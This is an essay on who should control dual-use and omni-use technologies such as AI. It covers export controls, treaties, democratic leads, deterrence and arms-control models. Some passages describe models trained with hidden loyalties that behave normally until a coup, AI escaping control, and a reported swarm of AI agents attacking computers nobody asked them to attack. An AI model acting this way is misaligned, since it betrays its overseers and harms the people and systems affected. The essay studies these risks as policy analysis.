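# Governing dual-use and omni-use technologies: who should hold control and what capacity it requires

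## What dual-use and omni-use technologies are, and how they can be controlled

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Examples include uranium enrichment plants, vaccine factories and advanced computer chips. Since the 1940s, governments have tried to keep the civilian benefits of such technologies while denying the weapons to others. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder because the same model can tutor a student, write accounting software and look for flaws in a bank's computers, and its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. An omni-use technology is one so general that it can serve almost any purpose, so no short list of dangerous uses covers it. Companies, governments and scholars disagree about who should control such technologies and what a controller would have to be able to do.

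### Dual-use

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term "dual-use" to export control, where officials needed a word for civilian goods that could help an army. The European Union's 2021 export regulation still defines it as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, as well as anything that helps to make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Hähnel finds this the most precise definition available but notes that it sorts materials without explaining what they have in common. Ethicists tend to use the term more loosely, for anything that can be used for good or ill. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) reports that both senses are in use and that there is no standard definition for AI.

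The difference matters in practice because a thief who uses an AI model to break into bank accounts causes harm that isn't military. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "dual-use" in a way closer to the wider sense. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks.

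Uranium enrichment is dual-use because the same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while a bomb usually takes about 90 percent. Uranium is easier to control because it is radioactive, inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment, and hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs it.

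A fermenter is a sealed tank that keeps microbes warm, fed and supplied with oxygen. Makers of vaccines, insulin and food enzymes depend on it, but the same tank can grow anthrax bacteria, and a thorough cleaning may remove all evidence of what it held. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting states, includes fermenters of 20 litres and above on its control list, which covers a great deal of ordinary industrial equipment. Officials deciding whether to approve a sale therefore have to look mainly at the buyer.

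Civilian and military uses of an AI model can share nearly all the same technology. The US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) gives the example of image recognition, which developers can train to find cats in online videos or militants in drone footage. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, told Congress that the technology that diagnoses tumours from x-rays can also help to surveil or target people. He concluded that traditional controls did not seem to apply, because AI is software, spreads widely, runs on standard hardware and has developers all over the world. His point about hardware has held up least well, because the most capable models now need thousands of specialised chips. Whether a treaty can limit a technology depends largely on how easily an observer can tell its military use from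 its civilian one (its distinguishability) and how widely it is used across an economy (its integration).

### Omni-use

Readers mostly know the term "omni-use" from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and head of Microsoft AI. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Michael Bhaskar name omni-use as one of four features that make new technologies harder to contain. The others are asymmetry (a small actor can do great damage), very fast evolution and autonomy.

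The word "omni-use" is at least five years older than the book. In Y Combinator's podcast *A.I. Policy and Public Perception*, dated 25 April 2018, the policy researcher Miles Brundage called AI "a dual-use, or even omni-use technology". The Congressional Research Service used the word in its report the next day, reasoning that AI could go into virtually everything. Neither presented it as a new word, so people who worked on AI policy were probably already using it, though it is unclear who used it first.

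The Congressional Research Service listed omni-use and dual-use as separate characteristics. "Dual-use" distinguishes acceptable purposes from unacceptable ones, while "omni-use" describes a wide range of uses, which makes that distinction hard to draw. "General-purpose technology", the economists' term for technologies such as electricity, also describes breadth, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), congressional testimony from a Washington think tank, applied it to AI. Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, also connects omni-use to control, arguing that every additional use makes a technology harder to contain. He contrasts a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, with a computer. The resulting advice is to favour narrow systems over general ones.

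*Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) makes the same point by comparing AI with older inventions. Lasers can blind soldiers and combustion engines can drive tanks, but people could assess each by looking at a particular application. AI can add new abilities to almost all existing technologies, so no single application shows what it can do. In *AI's Wave*, their review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs treat the omni-use idea as part of its core analytical contribution but find many of its containment proposals naive.

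Technologies with many uses are hard to control with a list, because listing the whole technology restricts millions of harmless users and listing particular uses leaves out new ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024) extends this objection to components, arguing that AI systems contain no distinctive hardware or software that a government could restrict without also hampering ordinary computing. That goes too far for the most advanced AI chips, which are designed for AI and which US rules single out by performance. But these chips also have harmless uses. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* mentions US universities that hold 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and doubts that every individual chip deserves the dual-use label.

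The World Economic Forum's *‘Ship Has Sailed’ on Governance of Dual-Use Technologies in Age of AI* (2018) quotes Kori Schake of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, who saw no effective way to ban or limit technologies such as AI and put her remaining hope in the professional ethics of developers. Four years later, the United States began restricting AI chips, which showed that a government could try to limit at least one input to AI.

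### Where control can take hold

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train the model by running data through it and adjusting the weights after each pass until its outputs are good enough. The computing power this takes is called compute and is measured in operations or chips. Running the finished model takes far less compute per user than training it did. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, the model is closed. If it publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it.

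A government or company can intervene at four points on the way from raw input to use, and each has an equivalent in AI.

| Point of control | Enriched uranium | Fermenter | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment | Uranium ore, centrifuges | Tanks, seed cultures | Chips and the machines that make them |
| Know-how | Centrifuge design | Growing and drying a microbe | Training methods |
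| Finished product | Enriched uranium, or a bomb | Vaccine, or a pathogen | Model weights |
| Use | Running a reactor, or an attack | Vaccination, or release | Access to the running model |

Chips are the most tangible of the AI entries. The Centre for Future Generations notes that data, algorithms and models move easily between computers, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can trace, and large clusters of them use a lot of electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares training with uranium enrichment because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. The comparison is weaker for outputs, because highly enriched uranium stays scarce once produced, while copying a model costs almost nothing.

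Know-how is the oldest concern and the hardest thing to control, though the law does cover it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists American precedents: a "deemed export" rule, under which telling a foreign person about a controlled technology counts as exporting it; arms regulations that covered cryptography until 1996; and a 1951 act that lets agencies forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions. The cryptography controls were liberalised after a long fight. Hähnel identifies tacit knowledge as a further limit on control, because people learn it by doing and carry it across borders in their heads. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open research question whether export controls should cover the secret methods of AI companies.

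Weights are easier to define than methods and just as easy to copy. The United States first put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025, in a framework that the next administration rescinded. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how controls later extended to access, when a letter to Anthropic, an AI company, required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Controlling access has a great advantage over controlling weights, because the company can withdraw access, while nobody can recall weights from the people who have downloaded them.

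### Four instruments

To control exports, a government publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check the item, the destination and the buyer against the rules to see whether they need a licence. If they do, they apply to an agency, which in the United States is usually the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials examine who will receive the item and for what purpose, then approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. They may visit the buyer afterwards. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) describes four groups of states that coordinate their lists: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Each member still decides on its own licences. US rules can also cover a foreign product if controlled US parts make up 25 percent or more of it. Wassenaar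 and EU controls exempt software that is generally available to the public. This exemption fits open-weight models poorly, because they cannot be recalled once they are published.

Under a treaty with inspections, states agree on a limit and declare what they have. Inspectors then visit, compare the declarations with what they find and report any mismatch, and the member states decide how to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these inspections for nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemicals. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Unlike an export licence, a treaty binds governments themselves, but it needs their consent.

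Under domestic licensing, anyone who wants to run a reactor or keep dangerous pathogens must first satisfy a regulator, then submit to inspections, and stop if the regulator withdraws permission. A similar system for AI would require developers to get approval before training or releasing a powerful model. It would cover a country's own companies, which can do harm without exporting anything, but not developers abroad.

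The fourth instrument is custody, in which a single body keeps the dangerous thing and lets others use it on its terms. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did this at national level by giving a federal commission ownership of fissionable material, and the United States proposed a similar international authority the same year. An AI company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers and sells access is also a custodian, though a self-appointed one. Custody removes the need to check many holders, but one theft, or one abuse by the custodian, puts everything it holds at risk.

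### Capacity, trustworthiness and regime type

The holder, meaning whoever decides who may make, obtain or use the technology, could be a company, a democratic government, an alliance, all governments acting together, an international body or some combination of these. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes national regulation, an international inspectorate, a non-proliferation treaty and an American-led partnership of allied states and companies. The choice of holder can also conflict with the analogies people use to argue for control. In an interview with Clark, by then at Anthropic, the journalist Derek Thompson said that people compare AI to nuclear weapons when they want export controls or treaties, yet the comparison also implies that private companies should not hold it.

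Governance capacity and trustworthiness are separate, and both matter whoever holds control. Governance capacity is the ability to see what people are doing with a technology, decide competently and enforce the decision. Trustworthiness is how unlikely the holder is to misuse what it controls, together with the checks that make misuse unlikely.

In Suleyman's account, China has the capacity to control technology but is not trustworthy. In 2023 its draft rules on recommendation algorithms and language models went well beyond anything in the West, but the state also used technology on an unparalleled scale to exert authoritarian power. Citing Western defence and policy insiders, Suleyman adds that China's military programmes face no meaningful barriers. Those insiders work for China's rivals, so this claim needs more support than the others.

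By contrast, the OPCW's inspectors answer to its member states and control no weapons, so they have little power to abuse. But the Centre for Future Generations doubts that bodies of this kind have the expertise to detect dangerous general capabilities in an AI model, and without that expertise even honest inspectors offer little protection. It is also unclear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first if such capabilities were found.

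When a state holds control, much of the argument about whether to trust it concerns its regime type, or how it is ruled. In a democracy, voters can remove the government in competitive elections, and courts, legislatures and a free press can usually expose or block some of what it does. Under one-party rule, as in Vietnam, a party monopolises power, but its senior members can still restrain or replace a leader. In a military junta, the rulers are a group of officers who depend on the armed forces and on one another. In a personalist dictatorship, such as Iraq under Saddam Hussein, one person rules, and neither a party nor an army can hold that person to account. Real governments shift between these types. Chile's regime, for example, began in 1973 as a junta of four commanders and within a few years had become largely the rule of one of them, Augusto Pinochet.

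## Arguments over who should hold control

Many people who want democracies to control AI argue that a government is less likely to misuse a dangerous technology if voters, courts and a free press can check it. They conclude that such governments should build the most powerful systems first and stay ahead. Critics answer that democracies can deteriorate too, or that racing for the lead is itself the main danger. They propose giving control to others, such as all states together, many separate developers, or rivals who keep each other in check. China and many developing countries suspect that the whole debate is a cover for keeping technology from them.

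### The case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Its members would secure the supply of advanced chips, withhold them from rivals and use AI to gain military superiority, while sharing the benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) explains at greater length why he thinks this is necessary.

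Amodei's argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. He expects that within a few years a developer may be able to run millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A state that had this workforce to itself could outwit any opponent, and it might keep its lead because each generation of models would help build the next. An autocracy could also use it to stay in power indefinitely. Dictators now depend on soldiers, police and informers, who sometimes refuse orders, and autonomous drones and automated surveillance would remove that limit. Amodei adds that nobody can stop the technology, because autocracies would carry on if democracies gave it up, and he concludes that democracies have to build powerful AI first.

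Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the threats because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. He therefore opposes selling China advanced chips, chip-making machines or data centres. He thinks withholding them would delay China by a few years, which democracies could use to make their own systems safer without losing the lead.

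In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described the entente as a coalition with conditions of entry. Members would trade chips freely with one another, coordinate safety rules, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Each would remain sovereign, and countries with different political systems could join if they met the standards. Anthropic similarly argued in a 2026 paper about competition with China that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

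Amodei argues that nuclear weapons may not prevent conquest by AI. Powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment for retaliation. Better defences don't reassure him either, because they would need equally powerful AI, so it would still matter who has it. He adds that even under a balance of power, each government could still crush its own people. Amodei admits that some of this may not be feasible. His arguments will mostly persuade readers who already accept his forecast of how capable AI will be.

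In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead in AI. One country might have the best model on mathematics tests while another has AI in more of its factories and vehicles. Drones require minerals, factories, energy and trained crews as well as AI. For Bauschard, a lead matters only when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Amodei's nearest answer is to compare a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. The comparison conveys how much he fears falling behind, but it doesn't show how better software becomes better weapons.

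Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as a reliable tool of the state. This objection is weaker. Amodei argues that a Chinese lead would be dangerous either way, because Chinese developers might lose control of their systems, and if they kept control, China could dominate democracies militarily.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the race itself harms US national security, whatever one thinks of China. He thinks developers are on course to build systems that nobody can control, in which case it would not matter which country had built them.

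Amodei has since moved some way towards this view. In January 2026 he called substantially slowing the technology untenable, but by September he was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in an incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating limits among democracies and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. But as Bauschard notes, he would still let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

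### Capture from within

Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second in his list of threats, ahead of smaller autocracies and AI companies. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They observe that nobody has ever seized a state alone, because soldiers have to obey the plotters and officials have to keep the government running. If AI could do this work, a small group would need fewer people's consent, even in an established democracy.

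They describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put that person's orders above the law. A company's leaders, or an intruder, could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the armed forces later adopt, and the model would behave normally until the coup. Or a few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way to power. In all three cases, laws against coups would offer less protection than usual, because they depend mainly on people refusing to take part.

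Surveillance law has a similar weakness. Amodei points out that the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. Sorting through the recordings would have been difficult until now, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of millions of citizens.

None of this makes an autocracy a safer holder, because a dictator has already overcome most of the obstacles that a coup plotter in a democracy would face. Supporters of a democratic lead can therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that democracies need stronger limits. Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance, domestic mass propaganda and the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own population. He might also let a court or review panel switch such weapons off, and he would give people facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.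 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with coups and ensuring that no small group has sole access to the strongest capabilities.

Such limits may be hard to reconcile with a race against China. A government trying to stay ahead has reason to keep its best models secret, restrict who can use them and move quickly. Doing so also makes it easier for a few insiders to misuse the models. A democracy that gives up some secrecy to allow outside checks may lose part of its lead through theft. The size of that loss is unclear, and much of the case for a democratic lead depends on it being small.

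Companies are the other obvious candidates, because they already have the models and the expertise. Amodei ranks them lower as a threat because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, though he worries that they could use their products to manipulate millions of customers. In his June essay he concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone. The question of who should control it has since arisen in practice, in disputes between companies and the US government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. Amodei may be sincere, but a promise to slow down is worth more if someone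 outside the company can enforce it. His plan does ask governments to require outside evaluators at every leading developer.

### Shared and international control

If no government can be trusted with sole control, governments might share control. The United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946, and proposals for AI follow similar reasoning. An AI disaster would cross borders. Each state has some reason to misuse a monopoly, and its rivals would not accept one, so any stable arrangement would have to include them.

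Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomes Amodei's proposal to let governments block dangerous models but argues that global risks need global governance and that a closed group of states cannot provide it. The most restrictive of these proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while leaving current, safe applications available. Because the parties would not trust each other, much of the proposal concerns verification.

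This would give a share of control to the government that Amodei considers the greatest threat. Scher and colleagues can accept that because they worry most about AI that escapes everyone's control, which would be as bad for Beijing as for Washington. Amodei also takes that risk seriously, but he worries more that AI will obey an autocrat. People who agree about almost everything else can disagree here, depending on which outcome they think is more likely.

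In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that an agreement to stop developing AI would be unenforceable. He sees no way to persuade authoritarian governments to give up AI, because it has so much economic and military value. He makes a partial exception for biological weapons, since even dictatorships don't want terrorists to cause a pandemic.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to slow down under a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should therefore aim for a mutual deal and be prepared to encourage one by threatening to throttle China, or hold it back. China's refusal to stay second is a problem for Amodei's plan, because China would have little reason to sign an agreement that preserved the democratic lead, and an agreement on equal terms would give up that lead. *The U.S. and China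 Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, suggests a smaller first step, in which the two governments could agree on which safety problems are urgent and share research on them. Such talks require little trust between the two sides, but they don't settle who should hold control.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for strong control, one about technology as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put it back once they have drawn it.

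*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes Bostrom's best-known example. Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear physics or tried to eliminate all glass and metal. If they had failed, people might have kept destroying cities until nobody was left who could assemble another bomb. Real nuclear bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be guarded. This was lucky, since nobody knew beforehand how difficult a bomb would be to build.

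Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent individuals from doing highly illegal things, the world has limited ability to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that someone will probably want to cause destruction. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

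Since nobody can make everyone's motives safe, Bostrom concentrates on the other two features. Preventive policing would deal with the person who builds a bomb in a kitchen, and at the extreme would mean watching everyone all the time. Global governance would deal with states that harm each other because each gains from it, as in an arms race. Protection against every kind of black ball would require both.

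Bostrom's conclusion is more cautious than many summaries of it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* calls the argument a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons could outweigh. Bostrom adds that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. A reader replying to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that Bostrom considers mass surveillance necessary only if a technology is so dangerous that, for instance, one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions.

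The main objection is that whoever holds these powers could abuse them. A government able to stop every bomb-maker could also stop every dissident, and if a world authority became tyrannical, there would be no other country to flee to or to intervene. The damage could reach Bostrom's own threshold. The timing makes this worse, because states would have to build the apparatus before anyone drew a black ball, and people would live under it without knowing whether they needed it. Writing about AI and biological weapons, Amodei similarly worries that overreacting to terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Bostrom acknowledges such drawbacks. His argument still challenges people who reject all strong controls, because they have to hope that every future technology will be as hard to misuse as the atomic bomb.

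### Many holders or few

Supporters of openness want to avoid concentrated power by spreading AI among as many developers and users as possible. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for publishing model weights. He reasoned that hostile states would probably steal closed models anyway, and that if everyone had access to AI, large institutions with more computing power could keep smaller malicious actors in check. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models to a few companies and governments, while everyone else would lose the means to study those models or defend themselves.

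Both arguments assume that well-meaning users can undo most of the harm that others cause. This is plausible for software flaws, because the people who find a flaw can repair it, but less plausible for biology. Amodei notes that a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas defence requires people to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. Even a thousand well-meaning users may be unable to stop a pandemic started by one attacker, and the developer could not recall the released weights afterwards. Zuckerberg himself wrote in 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release.

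An advocate of openness could answer that developers should publish most models and withhold those that would help someone make a biological weapon. That seems sensible, but somebody would have to test the models and decide which to withhold. Weights alone also do less to equalise power than they may seem to, because a person with a downloaded model can run a few copies, while a government with large data centres can run millions. Open weights might therefore help an attacker without enabling ordinary citizens to check a state's power.

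Suppose, for illustration, that ten independent holders each have a 1 percent chance of misusing a technology in any year. The chance of at least one misuse over ten years is then about 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With a single holder it is only about 10 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), but nobody else has the technology, so nobody can check that holder. Different assumptions would give very different results.

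| Arrangement | Yearly chance that each holder attempts misuse | Chance of at least one misuse in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 10% |
| One holder, made worse by the absence of checks | 10% | 65% |
| Ten separate holders | 1% | 63% |
| Ten separate holders who deter one another | 0.1% | 10% |
| Ten holders, at least two of whom must act together | 1% | 4% |

One holder is no safer than ten if having no rivals makes it ten times as likely to misuse its power. If ten holders restrain each other enough to reduce each one's chance of misuse to 0.1 percent, their combined risk is about the same as that of one holder at 1 percent. This assumes the ten act independently. If they all use the same flawed model or respond to the same crisis, they may fail together, and the combined risk moves closer to that of any one of them alone.

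Every misuse also counts as equally bad in the table. With the original numbers, ten holders would commit an average of one misuse in ten years, and a single holder would commit 0.1. A single holder would therefore do more expected harm if each of its misuses were more than ten times as damaging. This could easily be true of a coup or a conquest, where other holders might have intervened, so worries about tyranny favour having several holders. It is less likely for an engineered pandemic, which could be equally deadly whoever released it, so worries about pandemics favour having few.

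The last row of the table represents shared control, in which misuse requires at least two holders to attempt it in the same year, lowering the risk to about 4 percent. Requiring all ten to agree would make misuse almost impossible, but any one of them could then also block beneficial uses. The result again depends on the holders being independent, because a government that could pressure the others into agreeing would in effect hold control alone.

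### Deterrence between rivals

Another proposal would let rival states restrain each other without a common authority. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

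*Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter from Hendrycks's organisation, sets out the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state builds superintelligence and keeps control of it, it can threaten its rivals' security. If it loses control, every state is in danger. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for example with cyberattacks. Knowing this, a state may decide not to try. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate.

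The nuclear comparison leaves out an important difference in timing and information. A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows it has been attacked and can respond with its surviving weapons. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, without knowing how close the rival is. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM therefore has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. It predicts that the uncertainty will cause miscalculation and conflict.

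A simple calculation, again only an illustration, shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose that sabotage is certain to work, and that a state will attack whenever its expected loss from waiting exceeds the harm it would suffer from attacking, including any retaliation. If it thinks a rival's superintelligence would be 100 times as bad for it as that harm, it will attack once it believes the project has more than a 1 percent chance of being about to succeed. If the stakes were larger, it would attack on even less evidence. The fear that is meant to discourage dangerous projects could therefore also lead a state to attack a harmless one.

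Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance. In their view, the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone makes a policy of it, and the right measures can make the situation more stable. This fairly answers critics who blame the proposal for creating the danger, but it doesn't show that deterrence would hold. That would depend largely on whether each side could see what the other was building.

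The temptation is also a problem if a democracy leads. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed US companies were close to human-level AI. Beijing could see an American lead as its last chance to act. Deterrence also gives a veto only to states capable of sabotage. Most countries lack that ability and would have no more say than they do now.

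### Control as denial of technology

Many developing countries have long complained that rich states restrict technology to preserve their advantage, and China now makes the same argument about AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposed technological monopolies, unilateral coercive measures, and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development. In 2021 China had sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology that expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. The Assembly adopted it over the opposition of the United States and many of its allies. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, also rejected technological monopolies in its Havana Declaration of 2023.

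The argument is strongest for omni-use technologies. Almost any use of AI depends on chips, so a country that cannot buy them loses medical, educational and commercial uses along with military ones. The states that write the control lists are often the ones that sell the technology, and most of the countries that need it do not belong to groups such as the Australia Group. These critics argue that if the aim is security, states should negotiate the rules at the United Nations, where every state has a vote.

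Defenders of export controls reply that a government could not safely let the countries it suspects of building weapons decide what goes on the list. They can also point out that China passed its own export control law in 2020 and has since required licences for exports of gallium, germanium and several rare earth elements, which other countries need for electronics and weapons. China's controls make it harder to accept its objection as a matter of principle, but developing countries that control no such exports can still raise it.

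Members of Amodei's proposed coalition would share chips with each other and openly deny them to adversaries, and he wants other countries to see what they would lose by staying outside. He would eventually like every country to join, but the founding democracies would set the standards. Whether this amounts to denying outsiders access depends on what the standards measure. A country can stop using AI to spy on its citizens more easily than it can change its political system, so judging countries by their conduct would be fairer to outsiders than judging them by their type of government. It would also be harder, because someone would have to find out what each government was doing with its AI.

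## Why some technologies can be limited by treaty and others cannot

Governments can be judged by their conduct only if someone can watch what they do. Rival states rarely let each other look closely, because inspectors searching for forbidden weapons also see things their own government could use in a war. Political scientists use this problem to explain why treaties have limited battleships and long-range missiles but not cyber weapons or modern drones. The same reasoning makes them pessimistic about limiting AI by treaty, though their evidence covers complete weapons and not the chips that AI runs on.

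### The transparency-security trade-off

Two rivals that each build a hundred missiles may end up no safer than if neither had built any, yet states seldom agree to limit their weapons. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this incomplete, because a state that intends to comply could prove it by admitting enough inspectors. They examine why states refuse to do so.

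They built a formal model of two states, one of which might arm while the other monitors it. In each period, the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces, or offers to settle their dispute. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then chooses in secret whether to spend money on new arms. The monitoring state always learns of a successful effort but may miss a failed one. Inspectors make it more likely to notice a failed attempt, but they may also discover weaknesses in the other state that it could exploit in a war.

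Without a deal, the first state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and its rival puts up with this, arms in response or attacks. All of these outcomes waste resources that a deal would save, and the monitoring state can use the savings to reward compliance. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, k is its cost, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment. S is what the two sides save by having a deal. τ is the chance of noticing an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ, a number slightly below 1, discounts what happens a period later. The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the cheater's expected loss, because the reward ends once an attempt succeeds or is detected.

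How much monitoring a deal needs depends heavily on how quickly a secret effort could succeed. In a hypothetical example that ignores discounting, a deal saves 10 units, a secret effort costs 1 and success is worth 50. If the effort has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, its expected net gain is 4 units (0.1 × 50 − 1), and the monitoring state has to notice at least a third of failed attempts for the risk of being caught to outweigh that gain. If a faster technology raises the chance of success to 20 percent, the expected net gain rises to 9 units and the share the state has to notice rises to about 88 percent.

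Reaching that level may require inspectors, and they bring in a second condition. The monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather fight than keep the deal:

1 + δE(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

E(τ) is what the monitoring state would get by using the inspectors' information in a conflict, and it tends to rise as inspections become more thorough. N is what the inspected state would get once newly armed, and C is what it would get with no deal. The right side is the total value of what the two states are dividing, now and in the future. One state could exploit what it has learned, and the other could expel the inspectors and start arming. If these two options together are worth more than the total, no way of sharing the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

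The first condition sets a minimum level of monitoring and the second sets a maximum. A deal with inspections is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ_max

If the inspected state in the example could safely accept a detection rate of up to 60 percent, a deal would be possible for the slower technology but not for the faster one. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. It disappears when spies and satellites are good enough that states can do without inspectors. It also disappears if inspections give the monitoring state no military advantage, so a deal is always possible then, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheater would arm exactly as fast as it would have without a treaty, and its rival would see it at once, so neither would be militarily worse off for signing.

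The severity of the trade-off depends partly on how a country is ruled. Coe and Vaynman compare a state that has a free press and private ownership of the relevant factories with one where the army owns those factories and also protects the regime. Inspectors could discover much more in the second state, including corruption and dissent that its rulers hide from their own people. A dictatorship may therefore turn inspectors away even when it has no forbidden weapons, as Iraq did before the 2003 war. This makes refusal weak evidence that a government is cheating.

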